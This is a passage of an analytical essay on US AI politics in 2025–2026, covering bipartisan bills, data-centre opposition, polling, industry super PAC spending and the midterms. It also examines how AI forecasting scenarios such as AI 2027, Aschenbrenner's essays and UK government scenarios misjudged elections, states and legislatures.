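Some Republicans want stricter rules than most Democrats have proposed. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. A month later they proposed banning AI companions for minors. In November Hawley and another Democrat, Mark Warner, introduced a bill that would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

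Democrats disagree mainly about growth. In June 2025 Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania celebrated Amazon's plan to spend at least $20 billion on data centres in his state. That December Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, called for a national halt to building data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) recounts how several Pennsylvania Democrats used voters' unease about data centres in winning campaigns for Congress in 2026. In Los Angeles, Guardrails Alliance, a group founded by Democratic organizers and backed by technology workers, helped defeat Jimmy Gomez, a sitting Democratic congressman.

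The industry spent money on both parties. By July, Leading the Future had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats. It had also spent $8 million attacking Democrats, though almost all of that was against Bores, and nothing attacking Republicans. Two former congressmen, one from each party, lead Public First.

Worries about children, data centres and jobs made these alliances possible, and people can share them without having a view about superintelligence. Protecting children is the easiest cause for politicians of any party to support. When Trump ordered his advisers in December 2025 to draft a law overriding state AI rules, he told them to leave alone state protections for children and most state authority over data centres. Jobs are harder to agree on, because Hawley and Warner could agree more easily on counting the losses than on what to do about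 them.

Data centres became the strongest of the three in 2026. People worry about their effect on electricity bills, water and noise, and can object to one at a town meeting. A Gallup poll found that 70% of Americans opposed building one in their own area, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). In November, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Stan's count. Those measures were probably held where opponents had already organized, so they exaggerate national opposition, but the Gallup poll also found that most Americans were opposed. However, a vote against a local data centre doesn't show how voters want their representatives to regulate models trained elsewhere.

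### What voters want and how much they care

Pew Research Center and Gallup both recruit their survey panels at random, so members of an angry minority can't sign themselves up. In three polls, they asked the public to choose between clear options. Gallup ran its poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on American competitiveness in AI.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result |
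|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 12–18 August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | Are you more concerned that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough 58%, too far 21% |
| Gallup, 25 April–5 May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | Keep rules 80%, develop fast 9% |
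| Pew, 9–15 June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | More concerned 50%, more excited 10%, equally both 38% |

Supporters of the two parties hardly differed. In the Gallup poll, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans chose to keep the rules, and in the second Pew poll, half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited. Gallup's question is the most useful because it includes a drawback of regulation, slower AI development, although few people would notice that in their own lives. (The poll questions are paraphrased.)

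Voters may support a rule without caring enough about it to vote on it. Someone who wants strict AI laws but cares more about fuel prices will vote on fuel prices, and a politician can safely ignore that person's view of AI. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In 2025, about 1% or fewer named technology of any kind, whereas a fifth name AI in *AI 2027*. That scene is set in late 2027, so it can't be tested yet.

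AI had clearly become a bigger issue for voters by the 2026 election. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Exit polling also found that 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. This figure can't be compared with Gallup's 1%, because people readily agree that an issue mattered when a pollster names it for them. The question also combined AI with data centres, so it included voters angry about their electricity bills. It did not establish whom those voters would otherwise have chosen. In July, Axios had judged in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that no candidates were yet clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

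### What these forces explain

Companies' influence is easiest to see in the June 2026 order, because Trump called off the signing right after the lobbying. That timing is much better evidence than any spending total, though Trump may also have had his own doubts, since he often said that restraint would help China. The companies' influence probably came from personal access to the president, which disclosure reports and donation lists measure badly.

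The timing suggests that AI industry money didn't lead Trump to revoke Biden's order. Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel it. The Campaign Legal Center dates the industry's heavy political spending from late 2024 and writes that the industry's gifts to the incoming administration brought clear "returns". Those gifts came too late to have caused the promise, but they might have affected what Trump put in the order's place.

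Divisions within the Republican Party explain the failure of the proposed ban on state AI laws better than public opinion does, because Republican state officials openly opposed the ban and most voters had probably never heard of it. Public opinion may have made it easier for senators to abandon the ban, but nobody has shown that it changed any senator's vote.

It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victory in November. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, thought data centres were certainly a factor and that the promise to "beat China" had not persuaded voters. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits voters' anger over data centres with helping Democrats. But Republicans were defending an unpopular war in Iran, high fuel costs and rising prices, as KJZZ's *Democrats — and Elon Musk — continue to dominate midterm campaign fundraising* (2026)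 noted before the vote. Democrats won in many places, so the results alone don't show how much each of these causes mattered. The two AI networks' spending was also less than 1% of the at least $15 billion that American campaigns and committees had raised by October.

The election will affect AI policy even if AI played little part in it. Democrats will control the committees that can summon AI executives, but Republicans will still be able to block bills in the Senate. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that no AI law can pass there without 60 votes. A super PAC that wants to block a law needs far fewer allies in Congress than one that wants to pass it, so even the candidates Leading the Future backed in safe races may be useful to it.

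## Assumptions that led scenario writers to misread politics

U.S. elections and the votes needed to pass a bill barely appear in the scenarios, mostly because of how the writers worked. They treated "the government" as one actor and usually followed a single line of events. Each habit explains some of their errors but not others.

### The state as a single mind

Several of these works describe a government as if it were a person who either fails to notice AI or wakes up and takes charge. The political scientist Graham Allison criticized this kind of shorthand in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis. American analysts had wondered why the Soviet Union left its secret missile sites in Cuba uncamouflaged. Allison attributed this to construction crews following their usual procedure from home, where they didn't need camouflage, rather than to a strategist's decision.

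American AI policy in 2026 is easier to understand as the work of several offices with different powers and disputes than as the work of a single decision-maker. In June the Commerce Department used export law against two of Anthropic's models in the same week that the White House curbed the department's own testing centre. The Pentagon shut Anthropic out of defence work, but other agencies could still use Claude.

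The assumption that the government acts with a single mind best explains why the scenarios left out the American states. A writer who treats Washington as the only actor has no reason to ask what happens when California passes a law the president dislikes. The assumption also explains why the scenarios include so little between government inaction and government takeover, such as regulators who send companies questions, or testers who can examine a model but can't block it.

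Writers who expected steady escalation assumed that a government that understood a danger would keep acting on it. But policy reversed in January 2025 because the election had replaced Biden's administration, even though his advisers still knew what they had learned in office.

Treating the executive branch as a single decision-maker does little harm where one official can act alone. Biden's own reaction to ChatGPT mattered, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick needed only a letter to get Fable switched off. A writer who simplifies in this way may therefore predict the executive branch's first move in an emergency fairly well, but whether that move lasts depends on courts, Congress and the next president.

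*AI 2027* portrays disagreement within government better than most scenarios, because its officials and advisers disagree about whether to nationalize OpenBrain. But it shows this debate only within the White House.

### The single most likely story

Aschenbrenner told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he had a lot of uncertainty but often tried to tell "the modal story" because it was important to be concrete. A modal story follows the most likely course of events and leaves out the others. Kokotajlo built his 2021 story in much the same way, one year at a time.

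Dubach, who writes about finance and AI, argues that forecasters can often make fairly accurate predictions of computing power, investment and electricity use by extending past trends, but that elections, changes of personnel and coalitions don't follow such trends.

Suppose a political story has five independent steps, each with a 70% chance of happening as written. The chance that all five do is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. The story is still the most likely of the 32 possible combinations, but at least one step will be wrong about five times in six. An estimate of computing power that is 20% too high remains useful, but a story with the wrong president may be wrong about everything that follows. Even so, the writer should expect to get three or four of the five steps right, which is a good reason to score each step separately.

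Dubach's evidence is weaker than his argument. The first version of his review, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), appeared in May and counted eight confirmed predictions about technology and infrastructure against eight falsified ones about political economy. It named only four of the falsified predictions, all about AI policy, so readers cannot check the other four. They do not include Aschenbrenner's bet that real interest rates would rise above 10%, which Dubach listed as still open.

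| Prediction Dubach called falsified | Position in early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The leading laboratories merge "voluntarily" | They are still competitors | Not yet testable |
| Congress appropriates trillions of dollars | The Pentagon has asked for $46 billion over several years | Not yet testable |
| Democracies form a coalition to develop AGI | They have a network for comparing test methods | Not yet testable |
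| The United States tightens export controls | It dropped one rule in 2025 and eased sales of some chips to China in January 2026, then restricted remote access to others in November | Contradicted through 2025, mixed in 2026 |

It was therefore too early to call three of the four "falsified". Dubach now seems to agree, because his August version drops the count of eight and calls the political verdict provisional. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2027 or 2028, and others to the end of the decade.

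The successes need checking too, since the May version names only six of those eight. One is that the chipmaker AMD raised its forecast of the market, which uses a new forecast as proof of an old one. Another is the sale of advanced chips to Gulf countries, a political decision that hardly belongs among Aschenbrenner's successes in technology, especially as he had argued against putting the project there. Dubach's two lists are too incomplete and too loosely sorted to establish the contrast between technology and politics, though it is plausible and the outside grader of Kokotajlo's 2021 story had a similar impression.

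Aschenbrenner seems to have left out the coming election because he thought America would need his project whoever won. Telling a single story doesn't explain the omission, since he could have added a sentence on what each result would mean for the project. *AI 2027* has two endings, but they split at a committee's decision about whether to slow down, and no election is involved.

### Leaving policy out on purpose

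The British Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific questions, dealt with the many possible futures differently. In 2023 its staff chose five important and uncertain matters, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. They gave each one two extreme outcomes, which again makes 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted to choose five of the remaining 13. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) presents the results, which range from "AI Disappoints" to a world of powerful and unpredictable open models.

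The staff wrote all five scenarios "policy off", meaning they assumed the British government would introduce no new policy to shape AI. Officials could then add a proposed policy to each scenario and see how well it held up. If the scenarios had already included a British licensing law, officials could not have used them to find out what such a law would change. The office called it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030. It also left out any mostly favourable future because it wanted to give officials problems to solve.

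These scenarios therefore can't count as failed predictions that governments would pay little attention to AI, even though the office was drafting them while Britain prepared its summit and its safety institute. They did consider other governments, since cooperation between countries was one of the five uncertainties. No scenario scored above 3 for it on a scale from 1 to 5.

The Government Office for Science's new edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), again leaves out any intervention by the British government, for the same reason. It treats job losses as a separate, sixth uncertainty and has five new scenarios. In "Augmented Growth", international standards keep most systems secure, while in "Take-Off", countries race and neglect safety. The office gives no probabilities for the scenarios. It reports that departments across government have used the earlier set and notes that American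 policy has since moved from safety towards growth.

This defence isn't available to any of the six works compared here, because none of them asks readers to add government policy for themselves. The method also suits Britain better than the United States. British law has limited influence on what American laboratories build, so a story without it can still be coherent. A "policy off" story about the United States would leave out one of the main influences on the technology, because the American government decides where advanced chips may go and, in June 2026, caused a company to withdraw two models.

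Readers can also misuse scenarios by treating them as forecasts. For years, many readers of climate research did this with a scenario of very high emissions, which they took to show business as usual. Someone who reads only a summary of the British scenarios could make a similar mistake.

### What players did when they acted as governments

In a role-play exercise, several people with different aims make the decisions, so one author doesn't have to imagine them all. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 such exercises, each with between 3 and 70 participants. A game usually lasted four to eight turns, each covering a year or two. Players negotiated and took private and public actions, then a facilitator told them what had happened. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten was to be something the player thought only 10% likely, which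 a story built from the most likely events would leave out.

Role-playing has some experimental support. In research that Avin and his colleagues cite, people who only imagined themselves in another party's position were very bad at forecasting decisions in conflicts, and experts did no better than novices. Groups that acted out the conflicts were much more accurate. Researchers could measure accuracy because they knew how the conflicts had ended, but nobody can yet check a game about AGI this way.

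The games still largely treated each government as a single decision-maker. In the eight-player version, two people represented each government, one as president and the other as defence chief. No one played a legislature, a court or a regulator. In one earlier game, a single player was president of the European Union, although passing the real AI Act took years of bargaining among governments and the European Parliament.

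Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of a more developed version, Intelligence Rising, between September 2020 and July 2024, and drew lessons from them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Governments in the games made policy slowly and mostly in reaction to events. American elections disrupted long-term strategy, and a transfer of power to the right could set back work on AI policy. Full nationalization was easier in China than in the United States, where partnerships between government and companies were easier. Even when players had agreed to slow down, they found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common.

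The paper's finding about elections came closer than anything else in these works to anticipating Trump's revocation of Biden's order. The paper appeared in October 2024, three months before the revocation. It deserves less credit because Trump had already announced his intention, but Aschenbrenner had the same information and did not use it. The preference for partnerships has also held up in the United States so far, but Chinese nationalization has not happened.

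The games were less accurate about how companies behave. In them, American technology firms often clashed with their government over autonomous weapons, then settled in exchange for policies or resources. When the same dispute arose in 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost the work. Companies in the games also tended to stress safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Real companies may do this too, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training without a government order.

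This evidence has serious limits. It consists of what three facilitators told an independent interviewer they remembered, and it does not include a count of how often each thing happened. Since the same three people led the games, the 43 results are not independent of one another. The rules put states and companies into something like a race, so the races that appeared in the games can't be treated as a finding. The facilitators also noticed that even American players were bad at switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. This weakens the finding about elections, which depends on players portraying that change convincingly.

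Role-play can show only how the actors someone thought to include might interact. The AI Futures Project used war games in its work on *AI 2027*, but US states have no part in the story.

### When officials read the scenarios

A forecast about a government can change what that government does if its officials read it, and some officials have read these scenarios.

In May 2025, about seven weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Vice President Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some critics concluded that reading it had made him fear China more than AI, while others were encouraged that he hadn't dismissed a pause. His answer doesn't show that the scenario changed his mind, because he had attacked excessive regulation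 in Paris that February, before the scenario came out, and American officials had worried about competition with China for years.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, is harder to judge. It sent Congress its annual report on 19 November 2024 (USCC, *2024 Executive Summary*, 2024, covering letter). According to MeriTalk, the first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Two commissioners were still discussing the proposal with Axios (2025) the following February.

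Aschenbrenner had invoked the Manhattan Project five months before the commission did. Its members may not have got the idea from him, since Americans often make this comparison when they want the state to spend heavily on a technology. The recommendation didn't fulfil his prediction, because the commission can't appropriate money and Congress hadn't created the programme by early December 2026. But the idea had reached an official body well before 2026 or 2027, when he expected the mood to turn sombre.

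The recommendation may also have affected later writers. The commission wanted the Pentagon to give its highest priority rating to the supplies such a project would need. In *AI 2027*, published the next spring, OpenBrain's first defence contract has that rating. If a real contract ever gets it, the scenario will deserve less credit for the prediction, because the idea may have come from the commission. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) quoted the commission to show that the government might seek more control, then proposed ways to make a state project safer, including a board with legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. She took no position on whether the project was likely or desirable.

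A scenario can influence the policies it predicts, which makes its accuracy hard to judge. In *AI 2027*, the White House puts officials on an oversight committee at a leading laboratory in 2027. If officials copied this committee from the story, the prediction would come true, but that would be evidence of the story's influence rather than of accurate forecasting. If they instead read the story and prevented the crisis that leads to the committee, the prediction would fail because the warning had worked. Judging the prediction requires knowing what officials would have done without the scenario, and usually nobody does. The AI Futures Project stated in a footnote that it was not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hoped its story would not come true, but it can't control how readers respond.

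Some forecasters have more direct influence, as Hogarth and Christiano did once they worked for governments. Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund. Dubach points out that many of the trades Aschenbrenner has described could make money if governments took his advice, although the advice may be sincere.

So far the difficulty affects few verdicts, because governments have not yet taken the most distinctive actions in these scenarios. For smaller measures, the best evidence that a scenario influenced policy would be drafts, dated meetings or an official's own account of why they acted.

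### Must a story about AGI get today's politics right?

Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project have a good defence against much of this criticism. They were mainly asking what governments would do once AI could replace the best researchers. A scenario about that moment can be right even if it leaves out a Colorado law on hiring software. It may also be reasonable to expect a frightened president to override disputes that matter in calmer times.

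The defence also changes how to compare dates. The AI Futures Project itself estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. If that rate had continued, the eighteen months to October 2026 would have covered only about a year of the story, and China's first step towards nationalization, which the story puts in mid-2026, would be due around March 2027. That prediction has failed by the calendar, but it remains open if read as a claim about what China would do at a given level of AI. The same adjustment makes the American government look early, because it had bought frontier models, threatened to use the Defense Production Act and restricted a release while AI was still weaker than in the story at those dates.

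But the defence is only partial. Kokotajlo's 2021 story is explicitly about the years before AGI, and *AI 2027* describes 2025 and 2026 in detail, so both can fairly be judged on those years. The politics of weak AI is also hard to separate from the politics of strong AI, because governments will respond to stronger systems with the laws and officials they already have. If something like OpenBrain appears in 2028, the president will have the Fable letter as a precedent and will face a Senate in which the other party holds 56 seats. California and New York will have their own laws on the company's models, unless Congress or the courts have removed them.
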